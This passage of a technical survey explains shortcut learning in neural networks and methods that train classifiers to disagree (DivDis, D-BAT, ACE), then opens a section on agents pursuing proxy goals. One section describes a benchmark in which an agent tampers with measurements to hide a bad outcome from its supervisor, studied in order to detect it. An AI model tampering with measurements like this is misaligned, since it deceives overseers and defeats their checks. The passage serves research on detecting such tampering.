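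The bias can persist even when the simple feature is the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature could predict the right label only 95% of the time, while each slab feature could always predict it. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks of six sizes and kept the best result for each size from 180 combinations of training settings. These networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy, but fell to 50% when the researchers randomized the linear feature, so they had not learned to use the slab features.

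Two further experiments show when an ensemble helps. In both, a single network was right about 75% of the time. The first dataset had one noisy linear feature and many perfectly predictive slab features. Every network relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same inputs, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. In the second dataset, all the features were equally simple slabs. Networks with different initial weights relied on different features, so an ensemble of five improved accuracy by about 15% and an ensemble of ten by about 20%.

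These two results support the earlier suggestion that seeds matter mainly when several proxies are about equally easy to learn. Shah and colleagues suspect that ensembles do well in practice because they combine several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than because their members learn complex features such as shape.

### Which cues networks prefer

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared cues that people would find equally natural. They used drawings of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training images these properties always changed together, so one class might contain only small red triangles and another only large blue squares. They then tested each network on every combination of properties. With three classes, a network that goes only by colour is right on 100% of these test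 images if the labels follow colour, and on 33.3% if they follow any other property.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three very different architectures: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The feedforward network and the transformer used it so exclusively that they scored 33.3% on the other properties, while ResNet20 also learned size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was stable across ten sets of initial weights. When the researchers left colour out of the confounded cues, the networks relied most on size.

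A repeat of the test on photographs of faces used ethnicity, gender and age as the confounded cues. No cue dominated as colour had, but all three architectures tended to rely on ethnicity over gender, and on gender over age. Changing the architecture would therefore have done little to reveal that a classifier meant to predict age was predicting ethnicity instead.

### Why independent runs choose the same cue

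Scimeca and colleagues looked for the cause in the space of possible network weights. They first trained ResNet20 networks to use each cue by labelling all the combinations according to that cue. They then moved each network's weights a random distance and trained it again. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after large moves. Those that started from a shape, size or orientation solution drifted towards colour as the distance grew. The set of starting weights from which training leads to a given rule is that rule's basin of attraction. If the basin for colour is by far the largest, almost every random seed will produce starting weights inside it.

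They attribute the size of a basin to the complexity of the cue, which they estimated by finding how large a ResNet20 had to be to memorize the labels that the cue implies. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This matches the order in which ResNet20 preferred the cues. It also fits a theoretical bound on the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights computes a function $f$:

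$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants. The limit on a function's probability thus shrinks exponentially as its description gets longer.

However, the bound applies to weights drawn at random, and trained weights are not drawn that way. Nobody can compute $K(f)$, so the parameter counts are a rough substitute. The measured basins also don't follow complexity exactly, since the basin for shape was larger than the one for size.

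Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because a network may prefer one of two equally complex cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue indicates the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. When the two were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network preferred the circle even if it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks rely on backgrounds, which fill much of a photograph, instead of the smaller objects in the foreground.

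In synthetic data, amplifying a feature so that it varied over a wider range had the same effect, and the bias grew with the depth of the network. Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks, whose training approximates regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They proved that these networks prefer the more available feature if they use ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, but not if they are linear. They take this to mean that nonlinear networks cannot avoid the bias, although the proof relies on several simplifying approximations.

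Another explanation is that networks learn easy cues earlier. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) measured an image's difficulty by its prediction depth, the number of layers after which the network's classification of it no longer changes. In its experiments, this measure revealed planted shortcuts within two epochs (passes through the training data). Once a network has fitted the labels with an early cue, little error remains from which to learn another, as Li and colleagues argued for discriminative classifiers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly reports that, in photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, the shortcut was more available than the true label and the network learned it faster.

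These explanations risk being circular if "simple" just means whatever networks learn first. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several competing definitions of simplicity, including the number of pieces in the boundary, the number of parameters needed, and how easily a feature can be read out of an untrained network. Paren expects these to be highly correlated in practice. The experiments avoid this circularity when researchers measure difficulty separately from preference, as Scimeca and colleagues did with parameter counts.

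### When the preference reverses

If difficulty determines which cue a network learns, making the proxy harder than the intended cue should lead the network to learn the intended cue. Murali and colleagues tested this by joining pairs of images, as Shah and colleagues had. They trained a ResNet-18 four times on each pairing, then blanked out the proxy at test to see whether the network had learned the intended cue. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths of the cues.

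| Proxy cue | Intended cue | Accuracy without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR photograph (6.8) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 68.8% |

When the digit was the easier cue, the networks used it and ignored the photograph, although the photograph predicted the training labels perfectly. They did this whether the digit was the proxy or the intended cue.

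With the white patch, accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the four runs, compared with 3 or less in every other row. Some runs must have relied on the patch much more than others, so comparing seeds could have exposed the problem. The patch was also closer in difficulty to the intended cue than the digit was in the two rows where the digit was the proxy. This fits the idea that seeds diverge when cues are about equally easy, though three rows are too few to establish it.

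Architecture matters most when it makes one of the cues unusable. Murali and colleagues describe a task of classifying digits as odd or even, where every even digit has a white patch in the left corner and every odd digit has one in the right corner. An ordinary feedforward network learned the position of the patch. Deep Sets, an architecture that processes each piece of the image separately and ignores its position, could not learn this shortcut, so the patch did not harm it. Comparing the two networks would reveal the shortcut. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) study methods that train models to disagree (DivDis and D-BAT). They similarly summarize earlier work as showing that ordinary training arrives at the rule that best fits the biases of the learning algorithm.

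Most routine changes do not affect those biases. Shah and colleagues tried three optimizers and four activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) and found the same extreme preference in every combination. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues that the bias nevertheless depends on design choices, above all activation functions, and uses other activation functions to produce different biases. An engineer would therefore have to go beyond the usual options to change which cue a model relies on.

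What a network has already learned also affects which features it uses. Shah and colleagues started some networks from weights that already used the complex slab features, then added the linear feature to the data. Networks that started close enough to the slab solution kept using slab features to some extent, but even these came to rely partly on the linear one. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a related result in which pretraining on the harder feature narrowed the gap between how strongly a network represented the hard and easy features. It also describes similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

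### Transformers and language models

Paren compared a small GPT-style transformer with a feedforward network on cues of adjustable difficulty. Each cue is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn. In one experiment, a single string always gave the right label, while five shorter strings were each right 60% of the time. After training on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the reliable string if it had ten bits or more, unless the shorter strings had only two bits. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the feedforward network improved throughout, while the transformer often did worse.

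Results were more favourable with just two cues, one of them 85% reliable, where 80,000 examples were enough for both networks to use the better cue in every case. Unlike the cues in the MNIST-CIFAR data, these sometimes conflicted in training, so more data gave the networks more evidence against the weaker one. Paren cautions against using the study to compare architectures, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Still, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) cites earlier findings that transformers tend to learn simpler functions of bits than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

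Grammar provides a more natural pair of confounded rules. Turning "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question requires moving "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A model that had seen only sentences such as "The dog will sleep" could equally have learned to move the first auxiliary verb, which in the longer sentence is "can". *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) studied transformers trained on data that fitted both a rule based on word order and one based on sentence structure. On one of its datasets, transformers of every depth failed to adopt the structural rule, and those with more than four layers showed no preference for either rule.

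The random seed can strongly affect which rule a model learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained transformers on data that favoured the structural rule. All runs had similar training loss and similar accuracy on familiar sentences, but on unfamiliar ones some runs settled on the structural rule, others settled on word order, and others switched back and forth during training. Comparing seeds, or saved states of a single run, would have revealed that the models had not all learned the same rule.

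*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) plants a cue later in training, when a language model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An irrelevant pattern, such as a date, appears in every preferred answer and no rejected one. A model could thus learn to insert dates instead of answering the question.

### Few, artificial and known cues

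Planted cues can reveal a network's rule only if the researchers thought to test for it. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, the networks were right on all the images in which ethnicity, gender and age varied together, but their use of these three cues could not explain that accuracy. The researchers concluded that the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* identifies a similar problem when an image contains several shortcuts, because its measure of availability cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

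The results for natural images are less extreme. Hermann and colleagues found that standard vision networks could rely on irrelevant features more than their predictive value justified, and that making these features more available increased this reliance. They did not find the total dependence that Shah and colleagues saw with digits, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their own findings hold more widely. A handwritten zero is far easier to recognize than a car, whereas the cues in ordinary data may be closer in difficulty or may sometimes conflict. The experiments show that independently trained networks can all learn the same wrong rule, even when they could learn the right one. We cannot use them to estimate how often this happens in practice, because the experimenters chose the cues and the difference in difficulty between them.

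## Experiments that train models to disagree

The networks that read the digit in Shah and colleagues' images could have learned to recognize the vehicle, but nothing in their training rewarded them for it. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, first trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers on unlabelled inputs. It then uses outside information, such as a few labels, to choose which classifier to keep.

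In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, the unlabelled photographs would have to include some cows on sand or camels on grass, because the animal and the background indicate different labels only in those photographs.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training data appears over water and every landbird over land. On the group of test photographs where each method did worst, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%. The gain therefore came from the first stage of DivDis, which produced a better classifier to pick. On Camelyon17, which has no deliberately added proxy, DivDis reached 90.4% on tissue images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for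 the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

### Two measures of disagreement

DivDis and a similar method from the same period, Pagliardini and colleagues' D-BAT, both minimize the usual loss on the labelled data plus a weighted penalty for agreeing on the unlabelled data. They differ in the penalty. D-BAT pushes two classifiers to give different answers on every unlabelled input. For a yes-or-no task its penalty is the average over those inputs of

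$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that classifier 1 gives to answer 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the chance of two different answers if each classifier drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both classifiers give a cow on sand a 3% probability of being a cow, this chance is 0.06 and the penalty is 2.8. If one of them gives it 97% instead, the chance is 0.94 and the penalty is 0.06.

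DivDis instead pushes the answers of two classifiers towards statistical independence, so that knowing one answer does not help to predict the other. Its penalty is the mutual information between the answers,

$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first classifier answers $a$ and the second answers $b$. A classifier that answered "cow" to everything would also be independent of any other, so a further term keeps each classifier's share of "cow" answers close to an expected value.

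Lee and colleagues rejected maximal disagreement because a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another one still uses the same feature of the input. If each classifier answers "cow" half the time, the mutual information between their answers is 1 bit when the classifiers are identical or exact opposites, and 0 when they differ on half of the inputs.

Whether either penalty leads to the intended rule depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs where the intended and proxy rules differ. At a mix rate of 1, the two rules are opposites on the unlabelled data, so DivDis penalizes the correct pair of classifiers, one following each rule, as heavily as two copies of one classifier. At a mix rate of 0.1, the correct pair still has a mutual information of 0.53 bits. D-BAT does not penalize a confident correct pair at a mix rate of 1, but at lower mix rates it penalizes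 the pair for agreeing on inputs where both rules give the right answer.

### An example in two dimensions

Benoit and colleagues prove this dependence in a two-dimensional case, where each input is a point in a square centred on the origin. The intended rule assigns a point to class 1 if it is in the right half of the square, and the proxy rule does so if it is in the bottom half. The training points come only from the top-left quadrant, where both rules give class 0, and the bottom-right quadrant, where both give class 1. Every classifier's boundary is a straight line through the origin. They assume that ordinary training finds the proxy, and ask which line D-BAT and DivDis each find next. To make the comparison fair, they train the second DivDis classifier after the first, as D-BAT does.

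At a mix rate of 1, all the unlabelled points lie in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, where the rules differ. D-BAT needs a line that disagrees with the proxy on all of them, and only the intended rule does this while also fitting the training points. DivDis needs a line that agrees with the proxy on half of them, so it learns the diagonal that cuts both quadrants in two.

At a mix rate of 0.5, the unlabelled points cover the whole square. The intended rule agrees with the proxy on half of them, which is the rate of agreement DivDis favours. D-BAT must now also disagree with the proxy in the two training quadrants, where the proxy is right. It learns the reverse of the proxy, which contradicts every training label.

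The table adds the accuracy of each second classifier over the whole square, which follows from the geometry.

| Mix rate | Second classifier from D-BAT | Accuracy | Second classifier from DivDis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended rule | 100% | Diagonal line, 45° from the intended rule | 75% |
| 0.75 | Reverse of the proxy | 50% | Line 34° from the intended rule | 83% |
| 0.5 | Reverse of the proxy | 50% | Intended rule | 100% |

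The proof assumes that the classifiers are completely certain of their answers, which makes D-BAT's penalty infinite wherever they agree. When Benoit and colleagues trained real linear classifiers, D-BAT's line turned gradually towards the reversed proxy as the mix rate fell, instead of jumping. A small neural network behaved the same way. The original form of DivDis, which trains both classifiers together, found both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the intended rule at 1.

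### The mix rate in image data

The same pattern appears with images. Benoit and colleagues used Shah and colleagues' images, which join digits and vehicles, and varied the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images that broke the link between the two. D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and each lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other rates. Both fell to chance as the mix rate approached 0. This is unavoidable, because two rules that give the same answer on every unlabelled input cannot be told apart by those answers. Changing the weight on the penalty or adding classifiers did not make up for an unsuitable mix rate.

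The losses were smaller on CelebA-CC, a set of face photographs in which hair colour is the intended cue and gender is the proxy. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a mix rate of 1, 82.8% at 0.5 and 74.6% at 0. The sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8%, 86.1% and 73.2%. D-BAT's theoretical advantage gave it no practical gain at a mix rate of 1, where the two methods were nearly equal.

DivDis succeeds on Waterbirds-CC partly because the benchmark's unlabelled photographs have a mix rate of about 0.5, which favours the method. An engineer with a new collection of unlabelled inputs would not know its mix rate, because measuring it directly requires knowing both rules.

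### Disagreement on selected inputs

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) weakens the assumption. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) requires only a lower bound on the mix rate. It trains two classifiers to disagree more only on the inputs where they already differ most. In the experiments, the classifiers are separate output layers (heads) on a shared network.

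For answers 0 and 1, ACE considers two ways for the heads to differ. Either head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, or the reverse. It selects the $k$ unlabelled inputs with the highest $p_1(0)\,p_2(1)$, a set we can write as $T_{01}$, and the $k$ inputs with the highest $p_1(1)\,p_2(0)$, written $T_{10}$. The loss on the unlabelled data is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}}\big[-\log p_1(0) - \log p_2(1)\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1(1) - \log p_2(0)\big].$$

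If the assumed lower bound is $\bar{r}$ and there are $N$ unlabelled inputs, $k$ is $N\bar{r}/2$, rounded down. This form of ACE assumes that the two kinds of difference are equally common.

Suppose there are five unlabelled photographs and the bound is 0.4, so $k = 1$. The heads start with slightly different predictions because their initial weights differ.

| Photograph | Head 1: probability of cow | Head 2: probability of cow | Head 1 "camel", head 2 "cow" | Head 1 "cow", head 2 "camel" |
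|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Another cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cow on sand | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.32** | 0.17 |
| Camel on grass | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.30** |

ACE selects the photograph with the largest value in each of the last two columns and gives the two photographs temporary labels. For the cow on sand, head 1's label is "camel" and head 2's is "cow". For the camel on grass, head 1's label is "cow" and head 2's is "camel". The loss is 1.16 on the first photograph and 1.20 on the second. A training step that lowers the loss makes head 1 rely more on the background and head 2 more on the animal. The same step also fits both heads to the true labels of the labelled photographs. ACE then recalculates the table with the new weights and selects again.

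The other three photographs add nothing to the loss on unlabelled data. D-BAT would have pushed the heads apart on all five, including the cows on grass. ACE also raises the bound gradually from zero during training, so it doesn't assign many temporary labels while the heads are still nearly alike.

Daniels and colleagues compare the conditions under which the correct pair of rules minimises each loss. For D-BAT this happens only at a mix rate of 1. For DivDis it happens only when the rules are independent on the unlabelled data, which means a mix rate of 0.5 if each rule gives each answer half the time. For ACE it happens whenever the assumed bounds are no higher than the true rates. A bound that is too high forces ACE to select some inputs on which the rules agree, and the correct pair then incurs a loss for being right about them. A reliable method needs the correct pair to minimise its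 loss, but this is not sufficient. The correct pair also minimises the ordinary training loss, because it fits the labelled data perfectly, yet ordinary training finds only the proxy.

### ACE's results across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six completely confounded datasets, five of images or points and one of text, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They measured how well the two heads recovered both rules, using test labels to match each head to a rule. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below 0.5. With a bound of 0.1, it was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. DivDis again peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. A low bound is therefore safe but lowers accuracy, because ACE then uses only a few of the inputs that separate the rules.

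They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds data, where the confounding is incomplete because a few labelled photographs show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

| Method | Bird type, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
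| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

ACE with the higher bound was only slightly better than DivDis at identifying bird type, and the difference was within the variation between runs. Its other head learned the background much more cleanly than DivDis's did. D-BAT did worse than ordinary training on bird type, with a standard deviation of 19 points in average accuracy. Daniels and colleagues think D-BAT needs its first classifier to follow one rule cleanly, which incomplete confounding prevents.

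To choose the bound without labels, they propose training ACE with a range of bounds and picking the highest one that does not raise held-out loss much. The loss gave a strong signal on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on the more realistic ones. However, they knew the true mix rates and test results when they set the cut-off, which they call somewhat ad hoc. The whole comparison also comes from ACE's developers, who have a patent pending on the method.

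### Detecting tampered measurements

A benchmark by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues studies this problem in a setting closer to the supervision of AI systems. An agent acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. In one task, "Diamond in a Vault", the outcome depends on a diamond that the vault should protect. The measurements are always accurate on a trusted set of examples, but on an untrusted set the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The intended rule is "the outcome was good" and the proxy rule is "every measurement indicates a good outcome". Both rules give the same answer on every trusted example and differ only when tampering hides a bad outcome, which is the case a supervisor most needs to detect.

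A method has to separate real successes from faked ones on the untrusted set, and is scored by AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC in Shah and colleagues' experiments. About 10% of the untrusted examples were faked, which suggested a bound of 0.1 for ACE.

In this task, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two rules can differ only when the measurements indicate success but the outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues therefore dropped one of the two sums from ACE's loss. This also shows which head to keep, because the head that follows the intended rule must answer "bad" wherever the heads differ. Knowledge of how the data arose was thus used instead of labels to identify the intended rule.

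They tested ACE and DivDis with two language models, CodeGen-350M on "Diamond in a Vault" and Pythia-1B on "Generated Stories", and averaged the results over eight seeds. Both methods beat two simple baselines, and ACE did better than DivDis, especially on "Generated Stories". A third method beat them on both tasks, with scores of 0.985 and 0.961. It trains a small classifier to recognize untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, a sign of failed tampering. ACE scored within 0.01 of it on "Diamond in a Vault" but was further behind on "Generated Stories".

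ACE used only the trusted labels and the unlabelled untrusted examples, so it could still help if an agent tampered so well that the measurements never contradicted one another. The benchmark did not test this, because its agents did leave contradictions. Daniels and colleagues also state two general limits of ACE: it is sensitive to the assumed bound, and its heads may learn to disagree because of features unrelated to either rule. The untrusted examples in this benchmark are harder than the trusted ones in every respect, which gives the heads more such features to use.

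### The choice of network

Even at a suitable mix rate, the result depends on which rules the network learns easily. Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining (earlier training on ImageNet). The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for five of them. The researchers counted only the better of the two classifiers, so the failures come from the diversity stage, not from the choice between classifiers.

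| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The second-best combination scored about 10 points lower than the best for D-BAT and 21 points lower for DivDis. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in several styles, the vision transformer pretrained with labels was the best combination instead, and the second best scored about 15 to 17 points lower. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was not a useful guide for choosing a combination. The masked autoencoder (MAE) was the most accurate of the pretrained networks on ImageNet but scored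 well below the best in every case.

DivDis's best score here, 70.5%, is below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. The gap may be because Benoit and colleagues turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies in training and used a different version of the photographs.

The right architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups and used that division as the intended rule. They added two hidden proxy rules, one easier for a plain feedforward network to learn and one easier for a ResNet-18. All three rules assigned the same labels to the training images. D-BAT's first classifier learns the proxy that is easier for its architecture, so the second can recover the intended rule only if that proxy has a mix rate of 1 in the unlabelled data.

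| Unlabelled images | Feedforward network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The feedforward network's proxy has a mix rate of 1, the ResNet's 0.5 | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's proxy has a mix rate of 1, the feedforward network's 0.5 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training data were the same in both rows, but each architecture scored close to chance (50%) in the row that suited the other. An engineer who had compared the two architectures on one set of unlabelled images could have picked the wrong one for the next set.

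### Diverse models that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain on Waterbirds-CC or Office-Home from training a third, fourth or fifth classifier in case the first two missed the intended rule. With DivDis, accuracy fell as the number of classifiers rose to 64. The researchers suspect that averaging over all pairs of classifiers makes the penalty hard to optimize, which would be a problem with the method, not with diversity itself.

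They also prove that diversity alone cannot guarantee success. For $N$ unlabelled inputs in a yes-or-no task, one can find $2N - 1$ classifiers that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the inputs, although none of them is right on more than half.

With four inputs, six of the seven classifiers are each wrong on a different pair of inputs, and the seventh is wrong on all four. Any two of the seven differ on at least two inputs, so the set meets the diversity requirement, yet no member does better than guessing. The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of $2N$ strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these differences and can turn any one string into the correct labels. Every other string must then be wrong on at least half of the inputs.

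The proof assumes that the classifiers can assign any labels to new inputs. Real networks are strongly biased towards some rules, and two classifiers can succeed only because of this bias. But the bias need not favour the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues measured it by training two networks on the labels that a classifier had produced and checking how often they agreed on new inputs. On CIFAR-10, the two networks agreed on 83% of images for the intended rule, 63% for random labels and 81–82% for the rules that D-BAT and DivDis had found. Networks could therefore learn the discovered rules about as consistently as the intended one, although those rules were right on only 57–60% of the test images.

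On Waterbirds without pretraining, the rules that D-BAT and DivDis discovered were easier to learn consistently than the intended rule, with 89–91% agreement between retrained copies compared with 84%. This agreement did not reveal that the discovered rules were wrong on more than two thirds of the worst group. Pretraining raised accuracy on that group to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, although agreement was slightly lower, at 86% for both.

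### Diversity that exists only in the outputs

Other training methods produce measurable disagreement without producing different rules. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, examined the apparently natural idea of training an ensemble as a single model. Instead of minimizing each member's error separately, joint training minimizes the error of their average. For squared error, if $f_j$ is a member's prediction, $\bar{f}$ the average and $y$ the true value, then

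$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j - \bar{f})^2.$$

The last term is the members' disagreement, so joint training rewards it directly. Members can increase it without learning anything different. If two members both predict 20 degrees, one can move to 25 and the other to 15. Their average is still 20, but the disagreement term rises from 0 to 25.

Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion and found signs of it in four regression tasks. As training approached the fully joint form, disagreement rose until it often exceeded the ensemble's error. Subtracting a constant from each member's predictions, which left the average unchanged, removed about half of the disagreement. Deleting some members at random greatly increased the error, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled out. In all eight comparisons on ImageNet, joint training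 was 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than independent training.

Joint training acts on labelled data, so these results do not apply directly to DivDis or ACE. But they show that a disagreement score can rise for reasons unrelated to the rules the models follow. Lee and colleagues describe a version of this problem in their objection to exact opposites.

Another approach is to train models to use different features internally. Some researchers have trained ensembles to have dissimilar internal representations. Teney and colleagues penalize two networks if the same parts of a training input influence both of their outputs in the same way, which requires no unlabelled data. When Lee and colleagues implemented this method, it scored 33.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds-CC, no better than the ordinary ensemble's 34.8%, possibly because models can use different parts of an input and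 still follow the same rule. For example, one network could read the top half of a digit and another the bottom half, and both would give the same answer. With unlabelled inputs on which different rules give different answers, one could measure whether the models' answers differ.

### Disagreement as a test for harmful shift

Training for disagreement can also be useful when nobody intends to replace the original model. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses it to detect whether new inputs differ from the training data in a way that may make a model unreliable. The method trains a second model, called a constrained disagreement classifier, using the same model type and training procedure as the model already in use. The classifier must disagree with the original on as many of the new inputs as possible while performing about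 as well as the original on inputs like the training data.

For a task with $N$ classes, the penalty on a new input $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{1-N}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log g_c(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the original model's answer and $g_c(x)$ is the probability that the new classifier gives to class $c$. Minimizing it moves probability away from the original answer and spreads it over the others. With two classes, this amounts to reversing the label. The weight on this term is $1/(m+1)$ for $m$ new inputs. With ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them is worth 10/11 of a point, less than one correctly classified training example, so fitting the training data always comes first.

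Models can be trained to disagree somewhat even on familiar inputs, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on fresh inputs from the training source and compare the two disagreement rates. If the models disagree much more on the new inputs, the training data do not settle the answers there. They report that the test outperformed existing methods on image and tabular data, particularly with small samples of new inputs, some as small as ten.

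For the ten classifiers that had learned "grass means cow", this approach has a clear advantage over looking for disagreement among them. A classifier trained to disagree could fit every training photograph by using the animal instead of the grass, and would then differ from the ten on exactly the inputs where the grass rule gives the wrong answer. The test would show the engineer that other answers are compatible with the training data, but not whether the original answers were wrong. It also depends on the rate of disagreement across a whole collection of inputs, so a few cows on beaches among thousands of ordinary photographs might not change the rate enough to notice.

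### Conditions for success

All of these methods need enough unlabelled inputs on which the intended and proxy rules differ. In the image experiments, Daniels and colleagues trained on batches of 64 unlabelled inputs, from which ACE selects about six when the bound is 0.1. If only one input in a thousand separates the rules, most batches contain no such input, and ACE then trains the heads to disagree on inputs where both rules give the same answer. Collecting more inputs of the same kind does not change this proportion. The engineer needs a source of inputs on which the proxy often fails, and finding one may require some idea of what the proxy is.

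The learner must also be able to represent the intended rule and find it more easily than the many other rules that would satisfy the penalty. The ResNet-50 without pretraining could presumably represent the intended rule on Waterbirds-CC, since the pretrained version has the same architecture, but training for disagreement led it to a different rule. DivDis and D-BAT exclude the first rule favoured by the simplicity bias described in the previous section, but the same bias still determines which rule the model learns next.

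Finally, someone has to choose between the classifiers, because the predictions alone cannot show which is right. This takes few labels if the classifiers follow the two rules exactly. At a mix rate of 0.1, they differ on about one in ten randomly chosen inputs, so an engineer needs 29 labels for a 95% chance of including one that separates them. If the engineer asks only for labels on inputs where the classifiers differ, one reliable label is enough. Lee and colleagues found that a single label sufficed for the joined digits and vehicles, and that on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with four labels beat two methods that retrained a network on 128. A person may also be able to choose without new labels. On a training image that both heads classified correctly, a map of the influential pixels showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

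A few more labels can also show whether any of the classifiers follows the intended rule. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of two classifiers is right on each input where they differ, and a classifier that follows the intended rule will be right on all of those inputs. If, after sixteen labels, one classifier had been right nine times and the other seven, neither would be following the intended rule, and choosing the better one would only select the less inaccurate of two wrong rules. But these labels cannot expose a wrong rule that both classifiers share, because they come only from inputs on which the classifiers differ.

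## Reinforcement-learning agents that pursue a proxy goal

The classifiers in the previous experiments gave one answer per input, but a reinforcement-learning agent takes hundreds of actions in a row, and most of them can be the same whichever of two goals it pursues. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other hazards to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so seeking the coin and running right were completely confounded. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves, as a general lemma, that training in an environment that fits two substantially different goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

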